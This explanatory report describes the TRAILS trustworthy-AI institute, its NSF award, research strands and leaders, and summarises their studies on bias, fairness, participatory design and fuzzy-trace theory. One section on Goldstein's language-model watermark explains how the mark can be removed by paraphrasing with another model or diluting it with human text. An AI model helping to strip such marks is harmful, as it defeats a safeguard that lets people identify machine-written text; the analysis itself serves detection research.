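# Who leads TRAILS, the US Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, and how

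## The institute and its leadership posts

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is a research institute run jointly by four universities in the eastern United States: the University of Maryland, George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists, engineers and education specialists. They study what makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems trustworthy, how engineers might build such systems, and how the people affected by AI systems could help design and govern them. Two federal bodies fund the institute. They are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

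TRAILS wants people to trust AI systems as much as those systems deserve. In the University of Maryland's launch announcement, *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the institute's director, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III, said that some people "overtrust" AI and rely on it for things it cannot do, while others "undertrust" it and avoid systems that could help them. TRAILS also wants to change who shapes the technology, and describes its vision as a move from "tech first" to "people first".

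### The founding award

NSF announced TRAILS on 4 May 2023 as one of seven National AI Research Institutes in the programme's third round, which totalled $140 million. The competition had opened in October 2021, when NSF (2021) called for proposals on six themes, including trustworthy AI, and offered each successful institute between $16 million and $20 million over four to five years. NIST agreed to co-fund the trustworthy AI theme. Applicants under that theme had to combine work on the foundations of trust, the building of trustworthy systems, and the ethical and social values of the people affected in one programme. Preliminary proposals were due in January 2022 and full proposals in May 2022.

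TRAILS received $20 million over five years, the maximum the call allowed. The award, number 2229885, runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. NSF commits the money in instalments. According to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial copy of federal award data, the first was $2.25 million, and the total had reached about $17.2 million by September 2025.

The award is legally a cooperative agreement rather than an ordinary grant. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) takes the distinction from a 1977 federal law. Under a grant, NSF provides money and monitors progress but otherwise keeps its involvement to a minimum, whereas under a cooperative agreement it expects "substantial involvement" throughout the project. It can advise on activities and review them, ask for more clearly defined results, and require the university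 to get approval before particular decisions or milestones. The guide's examples of suitable projects include research centres and projects in which other agencies influence the direction, and TRAILS is both.

The recipient keeps primary responsibility for the institute's work. NSF agrees not to take overall control or change the project's activities on its own, although it can suspend or end its support.

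NSF normally makes awards to organisations rather than individual researchers, and the recipient for TRAILS is the University of Maryland, College Park. The 2021 call required one lead organisation to submit a single proposal, with subawards (onward funding from the main award) for its partners. NSF would return linked proposals from several universities without review. GW, Morgan State and Cornell therefore receive their shares through Maryland.

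### The research strands and the universities' parts

TRAILS divides its work into four strands, which it calls "thrusts" or "trails". TRAILS's *Research* defines them as follows:

- **Participatory design.** Researchers create AI technology, and argue for its use, in line with the values and interests of a wider range of people than the usual developers and experts.
- **Methods and metrics.** This is the most technical strand. Its researchers develop machine learning algorithms and measures that reflect the values of the people concerned and help them understand how a system behaves and what it is good for.
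- **Sense-making.** Researchers examine how people interpret AI systems, and how far a system's reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability lead to an appropriate level of trust.
- **Participatory governance.** Here the subject is policy: how policymakers in the United States and abroad can foster trust in AI, and how they can encourage wider participation and accountability in its design and use.

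The award description, reproduced in the University of Maryland College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists the same strands under other names: social values, technical design, socio-technical perceptions and governance. It also gives more detail about methods. The technical strand includes tools that make AI systems more robust. For the sense-making strand, researchers planned to develop new measures with techniques from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and attitudes. For the governance strand, ethnographers were to observe TRAILS and its partner organisations and document how technical choices affect governance. The two planned areas of application were systems that spread information, such as social media platforms, and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones.

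Each university brings different expertise. Maryland contributes machine learning, AI and the study of sociotechnical systems, which looks at technology together with the people and institutions around it. GW contributes law, policy and governance, as well as human-computer interaction and systems engineering. Morgan State, a public urban university in Maryland, develops teaching materials and works with communities. Its faculty and students take part in all four strands, mainly through projects on AI and education, and Daumé said at the launch that the team would rely heavily on Morgan State for rigorous research with communities. Cornell contributes expertise in the brain and behaviour, psychometrics, and risk and uncertainty, along with some AI and law.

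Cornell's role was the least clear at the start. The University of Maryland named George Washington University (GW) and Morgan State as the universities joining it, and listed Cornell with NIST and several companies as a source of "more support". On the same day, GW's *GW to Co-Lead a New $20 million NSF AI Institute* (2023) listed Cornell, Maryland and Morgan State among the universities whose faculty would belong to TRAILS. TRAILS now calls all four universities partners.

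### What the posts mean

Three titles recur among the institute's leaders: lead principal investigator, co-principal investigator and site lead. NSF defines the first two in some detail, and the third is the institute's own.

A principal investigator (PI) is a researcher designated by the applying organisation and approved by NSF to contribute substantially to a project's scientific development or execution. When a project has several PIs, NSF's *Exhibit II-3* makes the first one listed the contact PI, with whom NSF officials conduct all communication about the project's science, technical work and budget. The 2021 call uses the term "lead PI" and also requires this person to have the vision, experience and capacity to run a complex enterprise that combines research, education, wider participation and the transfer of knowledge to outside users. At TRAILS the lead PI is also the director.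 The call requires a different person to serve as managing director or project manager, so the lead PI does not oversee daily operations alone.

A co-principal investigator (co-PI) shares responsibility for the award with the lead PI, to whom NSF gives a special role in communication. NSF draws no distinction in scientific standing between them, and they are jointly responsible for submitting the project's reports. NSF had the same rule in the 2023 edition of its rules, which applied when the TRAILS award began.

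A site lead runs TRAILS activities at one of the partner universities. The title is not one of NSF's categories of project personnel, and a site lead may or may not also be a co-PI. GW's launch release confusingly called its own site lead, the engineering professor David Broniatowski, "the lead principal investigator of TRAILS at GW". That title covers only GW's part of the institute, and the same release identifies Daumé as lead principal investigator for TRAILS as a whole.

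The table below gives the leadership as it stood in June 2026, from TRAILS's *People*, with the strand that each person leads.

| Name | University | Post | Strand led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal Daumé III | University of Maryland | Lead PI and director | None |
| Susan Ariel Aaronson | George Washington University | Co-PI | Participatory governance |
| David Broniatowski | George Washington University | Co-PI, GW site lead and deputy director | Sense-making |
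| Virginia Byrne | Morgan State University | Co-PI and Morgan State site lead | None; works across all four |
| Tom Goldstein | University of Maryland | Co-PI | Methods and metrics |
| Katie Shilton | University of Maryland | Co-PI | Participatory design |
| Valerie Reyna | Cornell University | Cornell site lead | None |

Daumé was still director and Broniatowski deputy director in August 2026, when the institute announced a new round of seed grants, small awards to start new projects.

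### Who formally counts as a co-PI

The table lists five co-PIs, but NSF allows one PI and at most four co-PIs on a proposal. An older NSF form, the *Grant Application Cover Page*, has the same limit. Unless NSF agreed to add someone after the award began, at least one of the five holds the title from TRAILS rather than from NSF.

Byrne is the most likely person. The University of Maryland College of Information's project page for the award lists Daumé and Goldstein as "additional" investigators from Maryland, and Aaronson and Broniatowski as additional investigators from elsewhere. Byrne would belong in the second group but is not listed. Shilton is also missing from both groups, but Shilton is a professor in the College of Information, and the word "additional" suggests that the college counts its own investigator separately.

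If that reading is right, Daumé is formally the PI, and Aaronson, Broniatowski, Goldstein and Shilton are the four co-PIs. That would fill NSF's quota and match the structure of the research, since those four lead the four strands and Byrne's group works across all of them. This inference is good but not proven. The official names are the ones NSF approves in its award notice, and the federal data that HigherGov republishes cover the recipient, dates and money but not the investigators.

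Byrne has led the Morgan State work since the launch, and whether Byrne is formally a co-PI makes little practical difference. A co-PI needs NSF's approval and shares the duty to submit reports, but someone without that title can still direct research and manage a university's share of the work. NSF also has a separate category, "faculty associate", for professors who take part in a project without being PI or co-PI, including professors from other universities.

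Byrne's co-PI title affects how the partnership looks from outside. It means that three of the four universities have a PI or co-PI, all but Cornell, where Reyna is only site lead. Without Byrne, only Maryland and GW would have one. TRAILS seems to use "co-PI" partly as a rank within its own leadership, which is reasonable, but its team page is therefore not a reliable list of the people NSF has approved.

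### "Led" or "co-led"

Two versions of the seed grant announcement, which appeared in August 2026 and share much of their text, also differ on who leads TRAILS. Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland's news site, called it a consortium "led by the University of Maryland". In its own version, TRAILS described itself as "co-led by the University of Maryland and George Washington University".

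This difference dates from the institute's launch day in 2023, when Maryland's headline described Maryland as leading the institute and GW's described GW as co-leading it. The institute's own website has not always used GW's wording. TRAILS's *NIST Partners with NSF on New Institute for Trustworthy AI* also describes the institute as "led by the University of Maryland".

"Led by" is the accurate term for the award itself, because Maryland is the sole direct recipient and its professor is the lead PI, as GW acknowledges in its own release. "Co-led" fairly describes how the two universities divide the research and the senior posts. Each provides two of the four strand leads, and GW also provides the deputy director. The budget supports "co-led" too, because TRAILS has arranged it so that no university receives a majority of the federal money. Neither term implies that Morgan State or Cornell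 shares the lead, although each has its own site lead.

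## Hal Daumé III: research, views and other posts

Hal Daumé III works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he studied mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University and completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California in 2006. He taught at the University of Utah for four years, moved to the University of Maryland in 2010, and became a full professor there in 2018. From 2017 he was also a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, which his *cv + bio* now lists as a former post. The University of Maryland's *Hal Daumé III* adds that he co-chaired the programmes of two major conferences, NAACL (on NLP) in 2013 and ICML (on machine learning) in 2020. In 2018 he was one of the first two diversity and inclusion chairs of NeurIPS, another large machine learning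 conference. His prizes include best paper awards at NLP conferences in 2016 and 2018, and a "test of time" award in 2022 for a ten-year-old paper on generating descriptions of images.

### An early method: copying the features

NLP systems often do badly on text that differs from their training text. A program trained on newspapers, for example, makes many more mistakes on medical abstracts. Domain adaptation is the task of making a program trained on a source domain, here newspapers, work well on a target domain, here medical abstracts. Researchers typically have plenty of labelled source examples, on which people have marked the right answers, but only a few labelled target examples. If they train on the source alone, the program doesn't learn what is peculiar to the target, and if they pool all the examples, those from the source can outweigh the few from the target.

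Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2007, proposed a remedy that fits into ten lines of code. It changes the data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. A program represents each example as a list of numbers, x, called features. Daumé's method gives every example three slots: a general one, one for the source only and one for the target only. It then copies x into two of them and fills the other with zeros:

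- source example: x becomes (x, x, 0)
- target example: x becomes (x, 0, x)

Daumé's own illustration uses the word "monitor", which is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware. Suppose that x has just two features. The first is 1 if the word is "the", and the second is 1 if the word is "monitor". After copying, each example has six numbers. The algorithm then learns six weights for each part of speech, and might arrive at these:

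- determiner: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- noun: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- verb: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

To score a word, the program multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the results. The highest score wins.

| Word and domain | Features after copying | Determiner | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", newspaper | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "the", hardware reviews | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
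| "monitor", newspaper | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "monitor", hardware reviews | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The word "the" is used the same way everywhere, so one weight in the general slot covers both domains, while "monitor" needs a separate weight in each. The algorithm learns which words are which from the labelled examples, so nobody has to specify them by hand.

The copying also gives a target example, loosely speaking, twice the influence of a source example when the program makes predictions about target text. Many algorithms measure how similar two examples are by multiplying their corresponding features and adding the products, written x·x′. After the copying, two examples from the same domain match in two slots, which gives 2(x·x′), while examples from different domains match only in the general slot, which gives x·x′. With K domains, the program makes K + 1 copies.

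Daumé tested the method against seven alternatives on 20 combinations of task and target domain. It came first, or statistically tied for first, in 12. On medical abstracts, the error rate was 12.02% after training on newspapers alone, 5.43% with pooled data, 4.15% with medical data alone and 3.61% with the new method. All eight failures were on sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in many genres. In those cases, training on the source alone beat training on the target alone, and Daumé thought the domains were probably too similar for separate slots to help. The method also needs some labelled target data, which a researcher may not have.

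### From error rates to harms

The 2007 paper measures a system's performance by its error rate on the target text, regardless of who wrote the text or who is harmed by the mistakes. About a decade later, Daumé began publishing regularly on those people. His CV lists a 2019 study of what industry practitioners need in order to make machine learning fairer, and a 2020 paper on the assumptions about gender in programs that determine whom a pronoun refers to.

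The most pointed of these papers, *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), criticises his own field. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP systems. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", kept the papers about social bias, and followed citations to find others. They compared the harm cited as each paper's motivation with the harm its technique addressed. Allocational harms arise when a system unfairly distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit. Representational harms arise when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, or fails to recognise that it exists.

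The papers' techniques often didn't match their motivations. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason and often focused on system performance instead, while 16% gave only vague reasons or none. Researchers also used "racial bias" to mean very different things, such as a program associating African-American names with unpleasant words, or rating tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets.

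Daumé and his three co-authors made three recommendations:

- Researchers should draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as serious in themselves, whether or not they lead to something else, such as a lost job.
- They should state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why.
- They should study the experience of the communities that a system affects, and rethink who holds power between those communities and technologists.

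The last point goes well beyond better research practice. Blodgett and colleagues objected that technical fixes, such as new datasets and better models, presuppose that a system should exist and leave the decisions to technologists. That is a demanding standard for a research paper. A narrow measurement can expose a real problem even if its author says little about social hierarchy, and the four authors themselves credited the earlier papers with "vital groundwork".

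### Two attempts to measure fairness

*FairPrism* (2023), by Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues including Daumé and Blodgett, followed the advice about stating harms explicitly. It introduced a dataset of 5,000 English texts produced by AI systems, each paired with the human text that prompted it. Half were replies, as from a chatbot, and half were continuations, as when a program helps to write an email. Older datasets often lumped different harms together as "toxicity" or "hate speech", relied on automatic labels, or covered only text by people. Those labels miss some of the harm an AI system can do, such as answering an insulting stereotype with a cheerful "Thank you!".

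Three people from a pool of 206 crowdworkers labelled each text, producing 15,000 sets of answers. They rated how far the prompt and the output each stereotyped people and how far each demeaned them, and identified the group concerned. They also recorded whether the output agreed with, disagreed with or ignored a harmful prompt, whether it attributed harmful views to a real person, and whether it would put them off using the system for particular purposes. The researchers kept every individual judgement because disagreement about harm is informative.

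This detail revealed differences between three automatic hate-speech detectors that their overall scores hid. All three scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but on texts that contained stereotypes and nothing demeaning, one was right 64% of the time and the other two 25% and 22%. The dataset covers only gender and sexuality, used annotators from the United States and Canada, and leaves out allocational harms.

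Daumé's work on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next, addresses unfair decisions. In *Promoting Fairness in Learned Models by Learning to Active Learn*, Sharaf, Daumé and Ni (2022) started by observing that most fairness methods treat the training data as fixed, but practitioners often collect more. A 2020 workshop version with the same title, by Sharaf and Daumé, cited a finding that 78% of practitioners who had tried to reduce disparities did so by collecting more data. Labels cost money, so the problem, called parity-constrained active learning, is to choose a small number of new examples that keep the system accurate while holding the disparity between groups below a set limit.

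Disparity has several definitions. Under demographic parity, it is the largest gap between the rate of positive decisions for any one group and the rate for everyone. If a hiring system recommends 30% of all applicants but 22% of one group, that gap is 0.08, so the system would fail a limit of 0.04. Error-rate balance compares the mistakes a system makes about each group.

The method, called Panda, practises on data that already has labels:

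1. The program hides the labels of some examples.
2. A selection policy picks examples, and the program reveals their labels and trains a classifier on them.
3. The program measures the classifier's accuracy and disparity on other data.
4. It adjusts the policy, first to improve accuracy and then to bring disparity back under the limit, and repeats the exercise.

Once trained, the policy chooses which new examples people should label. In the 2020 tests, with 400 new labels, Panda and an existing method, Fairlearn, offered the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. Panda was more accurate than Fairlearn and had better error-rate balance, but its demographic disparity was worse. Panda always met the limit of 0.04 in training but somewhat exceeded it on fresh data. The summary claim in both versions that Panda beats the alternatives "by a large margin" therefore oversimplifies the 2020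 results.

Panda meets only some of the demands that Daumé helped set out in the 2020 survey. It offers a technique against allocational harms, which very few of the 146 papers did, and it starts from what practitioners actually do. But someone still has to decide which groups to compare, which definition of disparity to use and how much disparity to accept, and the algorithm takes those decisions as inputs. They are ethical choices, and Sharaf and Daumé themselves noted proofs that some of the definitions are incompatible. Panda also assumes that the system should exist, and it gives the people affected by the system no say. It could be a useful tool within a fairer process if a developer let those people choose the definition and the limit.

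A more recent project comes closer to meeting the survey's demand that researchers work with affected communities. Daumé's *publications (by date)* lists a 2026 study he wrote with Katie Shilton, who leads the participatory design strand, and four others. They worked with volunteer moderators of online communities to design AI support around the moderators' values. The 2020 survey had recommended this approach, known as value-sensitive design.

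### Three studies from 2026

Much of Daumé's recent research examines what happens when people rely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for ordinary tasks. For example, a recruiter may read an AI summary instead of the résumé. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name affects that summary. They built 1,073 artificial résumés, matched them with real job advertisements, and varied only the applicant's name, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Four models then wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's suitability.

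The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The assessments usually changed little too, but occasionally they differed sharply, especially in the three open models. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers had two AI models act as recruiters and score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table covers summaries written by the open model Gemma and gives the share of cases in which the score varied by two points or more across the eight names.

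| What the AI recruiter saw | GPT-4o-mini as recruiter | Gemma as recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the AI recruiters read résumés directly, they consistently favoured some groups. When they read only the assessment sentence, that pattern almost disappeared, but their scores became more erratic. A standard audit would miss this because it compares group averages. Scores based on the full summary were on average almost as stable as those based on the résumé, and an employer is more likely to use a full summary than one sentence. Names were also not the only cause of shifts in the assessment. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name shifted it sharply, running the same name twice did too. Nghiem and colleagues used no human recruiters. All four models date from 2024, so the percentages may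 not carry over to current systems.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues studied personal writing, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysed results from 81 participants, who wrote some texts alone and edited AI drafts to produce others. A separate program measured how similar the texts were in style. Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing, by 0.55 standard deviations, and less like AI text, by 0.41. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations, and they resembled one another more than the unaided texts did.

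Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone. The study doesn't show whether they missed the traces that the program detected or didn't care about them. For a wedding vow, the couple's opinion arguably matters more than what a program can detect. The loss of variety is harder to dismiss, because no single writer can notice it.

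Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings have more at stake, because they often cannot check the answer. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, an app feature that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Participants each tried five tasks in a laboratory and then kept a diary for ten days, producing 418 interactions. In the diaries, the typical user input was 10 words and the typical response was 160. The app always began with a general description, and users could not send a question with their first photograph, so someone looking for keys had to sit through a description of the whole room first.

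Most interactions succeeded, but some failed. One participant rejected the app's answer that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 because she knew it could not be that old. A few others accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they could not easily check.

### Public views

When TRAILS launched, Daumé distinguished between people who overtrust AI and people who undertrust it. The participants who accepted the wrong readings overtrusted the app. The one who doubted the date on the salad had good reason to, so that was not undertrust. The study is too small to show how common overtrust is, and none of the three 2026 studies measured undertrust. Daumé described his plans for TRAILS in an interview with Castillo (2023), *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness*. He wanted people involved at every stage, from the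 first idea to governance, and fairness taught within basic AI courses rather than as an add-on.

He has also criticised the marketing of AI. TRAILS summarises one of his interviews as a warning that hype distracts from discussions about safety, and that companies sell how the technology works rather than what it can accomplish. In Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up*, he said that large companies' voices "get heard loudly already", and that he hoped to build a network of smaller companies and public bodies. His own CV of December 2023, seven months after TRAILS launched, still listed his post at Microsoft, itself a large company, as current.

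His views on autonomy are his most contestable. He told Technical.ly that AI research had traditionally focused on systems that operate almost entirely on their own, and that this disconnected them from the real world. In a later interview, as TRAILS summarises it, he argued that people should stop worrying about autonomous AI and think more about building systems that help people. His research offers some support. In a 2022 experiment described in TRAILS's *Hal Daumé III, Director*, a simulated agent that learned to ask a human assistant for information had up to seven times the success rate of an agent working alone at finding its way through unfamiliar places.

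The strongest objection is that the contrast between autonomous and helpful systems is out of date. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, with nobody guiding each step. Many users want exactly that help, and an agent that kept stopping to ask questions would be worse for them. The sevenfold gain came from much weaker agents, and the benefit of asking should shrink as agents improve. Autonomous agents can also do damage before anyone checks their work. On this view, "stop worrying" is poor advice even for someone who shares all of Daumé's aims.

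Daumé does not seem to have answered this objection publicly. Part of a reply could be drawn from the 2022 experiment, which assumed that any agent will eventually meet problems it cannot solve alone and should know when to ask for help. The question he raised with Technical.ly, whether the values built into a system match those of the people it affects, also applies to an agent that completes every task. Both points are reasons to keep people involved in what agents do, but they do not support worrying less about autonomous systems, and that part of his view now looks wrong.

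### Directing TRAILS and AIM

Daumé, the director of TRAILS, told Castillo that NSF had rejected an earlier proposal from Maryland, and that the work involved put him off trying again the next year. The year after that, he was still undecided when David Broniatowski of GW suggested a joint bid with Morgan State. The selection ended with a day-long interview, in which Daumé remembered having "four hours to convince these people to give you 20 million". He thought NSF cared so much about how well the team worked together because it expected some of the plans to go wrong.

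Daumé became director of a second institute within about a year and a half of TRAILS's launch. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* (2024) calls him director of the "recently launched" Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM), though the exact date of his appointment is unclear. AIM is a campus-wide institute that focuses on responsible and ethical AI. It builds on the university's existing research centres, including TRAILS, which Daumé also runs.

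He still held both posts in November 2026. AIM's *Hal Daumé III* describes him as its director and says he "also leads TRAILS", but does not explain how he divides his time. On his website, Daumé also lists 11 current advisees and three active grants. TRAILS has a managing director for daily operations, which makes holding both posts more manageable.

The arrangement could help TRAILS, since its director is well placed to connect it with researchers across the Maryland campus. It also gives him obligations to two institutes. AIM belongs to Maryland alone and TRAILS belongs to four universities, so their interests could diverge if, for example, both sought money from the same funder. There is no sign that this has happened.

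## The co-principal investigators and site leads

All six people who lead the research strands or run the Morgan State and Cornell sites appear to have stayed since the launch in 2023. The only clear change is that David Broniatowski has also become deputy director.

### Katie Shilton: where the public takes part

Katie Shilton, a professor in Maryland's College of Information, leads the participatory design strand. She studies the ethics of technology and data, and recently led PERVADE, a multi-campus project on the ethics of research with big data, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Katie Shilton*.

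UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?*, published in February 2026, describes a study in which Shilton's team searched academic literature and YouTube for examples of public participation in AI around the world. UMIACS doesn't name the paper, but the description fits a review by Magana Arango and Shilton, *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*. They searched Google Scholar, Google and YouTube in the summers of 2023 and 2024, using English and Spanish keywords, for projects dating from 2017 to 2024. They included only projects whose organisers had involved people outside the core research team in designing, evaluating or governing an AI system. They stopped when further searches found no new regions, methods or ways of thinking about participation.

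That left 95 projects, a deliberately varied collection rather than a representative sample. North America and Europe supplied 52% of them, while eight projects came from Asia, seven from Africa, six from Latin America and four from Oceania. The two researchers acknowledged that the choice of languages may explain part of the gap. Motives also varied by region. African projects tended to emphasise decolonisation and fair control of data, while those in richer countries favoured user-friendly design or technical problem-solving.

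In their review, Magana Arango and Shilton examined what participants did at each stage of building a machine learning system. They took the usual stages from a textbook by Daumé, added newer ones for large language models, and, for each stage, looked for projects that had involved outsiders.

| Stage | Example of public participation |
|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Indigenous people contributed stories and counter-stories |
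| Choosing data | Communities gathered text for translating African languages |
| Training and improving the model | People involved in a food donation service scored how much each factor should count, then chose the model closest to their beliefs |
| Designing the interface | Nurses helped to design the screens of a system for detecting sepsis |
| Auditing | Experts and invited guests at a 2023 security conference tried to make language models fail |
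| Deciding how to use the system | Wikipedia's communities worked with engineers to adapt moderation software to their own needs |

They found that hardly anyone had organised public participation in designing how people interact with large language models, whose users mostly work out their own prompts.

Magana Arango and Shilton then considered whether participation builds trust. They distinguished trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Someone who helps choose the training data learns what the system can and can't do, and may come to trust it for good reasons, but most of its eventual users will never have that experience. They therefore thought participation was an inefficient way to build trust, and more valuable for making systems trustworthy. Shilton similarly told UMIACS that developers can control whether AI is trustworthy, though nobody can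 control whether people trust it.

The review doesn't show that participation achieves either. It is based on project descriptions and on reasoning about the kinds of trust each task could support, not on measurements of trust. It describes the relationship between participation and trustworthiness as "complex and unproven". TRAILS has sometimes been much more confident. Morgan State University's *The Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) Institute* says TRAILS researchers believe that AI systems can have no trust or accountability without the participation of diverse stakeholders. That belief is still a hypothesis, though Shilton's review gives good reasons to test it.

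### Tom Goldstein: a watermark for AI text

Tom Goldstein, a professor of computer science at Maryland, leads the methods and metrics strand. A few months before TRAILS began, he and five Maryland colleagues proposed a way to mark a language model's text so that a program can later recognise it but a reader notices nothing. The method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) slightly biases the model's choice of words.

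A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The watermark adds three steps before the draw:

1. The program feeds the previous token into a hash function, a formula that turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
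2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma).
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.

With δ = 2, the third step multiplies a green token's odds relative to a red one by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. The boost has little effect where one word is almost certain. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, the model will still choose it more than 99% of the time. A simpler version of the method banned red tokens altogether, which would have made some ordinary phrases impossible.

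Anyone who knows the hash function and the rule for splitting the vocabulary can check a text without access to the model. The checker rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number that are green. A writer who doesn't know the rule should hit green tokens about γT times by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus over that figure, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time. Chance predicts 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the checker finds 50, z is about 5.8.

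Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of z = 4, which would wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. In the example, 43 green tokens would be enough to exceed it. The researchers tested the method on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary green, and detected 98.4%. The misses were mostly predictable passages, often where the model had reproduced human writing from its training data. When they excluded the most predictable quarter of the texts, they detected all of the remaining 375.

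Predictable text is the method's most basic limit. Computer code, for instance, often has only one sensible next token, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. Repetition can also make human writing look artificial. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will collect green tokens. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes this.

Removing the mark by hand takes some effort. In a 1,000-token text written under the simpler rule, with half the vocabulary green, an attacker who changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way could create at most 400 red ones, which would still leave z at about 6.3. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need to change roughly a quarter of a long text. A student who swaps a few words is therefore unlikely to remove the mark, but a second AI model asked to paraphrase the essay can replace far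 more than a quarter of the tokens in seconds. Mixing in human writing also weakens the signal. If someone placed the 100-token passage from the example inside 300 tokens of human writing, the whole would have about 125 green tokens out of 400 and a z of only 2.9, though a checker could still catch the passage by testing it separately.

A high z is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it rules out only a writer who didn't know the rule. If the rule is public, a person could choose green words on purpose to make human writing look like a machine's. A low z proves very little, because the model's operator has to choose to add the watermark, and someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. The method suits companies that want to label their own output, but it works poorly for catching people who are determined to hide their use of AI.

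*STAMP Your Content* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by having the owners of existing texts use Goldstein's scheme to watermark rephrased versions. The owners can then look for evidence that a developer trained a model on their texts, whether or not the developer agrees to use a watermark.

### David Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna: gist and detail

David Broniatowski, a professor of engineering management and systems engineering at GW, leads the sense-making strand. Valerie Reyna, a professor of human development, leads TRAILS at Cornell. Both use fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making that Reyna developed with the psychologist Charles Brainerd. Reyna also works on the neuroscience of risky decisions, according to the AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid*.

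According to the theory, people take in information in two forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact detail, such as "a 30% chance of rain". The gist is what the detail means to them, perhaps "it might rain, so take a coat". Most people, including experts, prefer to decide by the gist. Two people can read the same figure and act differently because it means different things to them.

Broniatowski applied this to AI in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report for NIST. Engineers often treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. As TRAILS's *David Broniatowski* summarises the report, he argued that they are separate requirements:

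- An **explanation** accurately describes the mechanism that produced an output, often so that someone can improve the algorithm.
- An **interpretation** relates the output to what the system is for, and to the goals, values and preferences of the person using it.

If a bank's program turns down a loan, an explanation might list the weight the program gave to each of 40 facts about the applicant. An interpretation might be that the applicant already owes too much to afford the repayments. The engineer fixing the program needs the list, but the applicant probably needs the interpretation. Broniatowski also found that people differ systematically, depending on their personality and skills, in how much detail they want and how well they can draw meaning from it. He concluded that designers should tailor a system's output to different kinds of user.

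For *Does Gist Drive NASA Experts' Design Decisions?* (2020), Marti and Broniatowski surveyed 41 NASA employees, whose jobs require mathematical ability, and 233 non-experts. They asked about the risk that tiny meteoroids or orbital debris would hit a spacecraft. In both groups, people's design decisions were associated with their gist of the risk, but the researchers found no association with their numerical estimates. Showing some non-experts an expert's gist changed their own gist, whereas numerical information about the risk did not.

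The result for experts should be treated with some caution, because a survey of only 41 of them could easily miss a modest effect of the numbers, and answering a questionnaire isn't the same as designing a spacecraft. The result for non-experts is more directly relevant to AI, since developers who want the public to understand a system's risks may achieve little by publishing accuracy figures alone.

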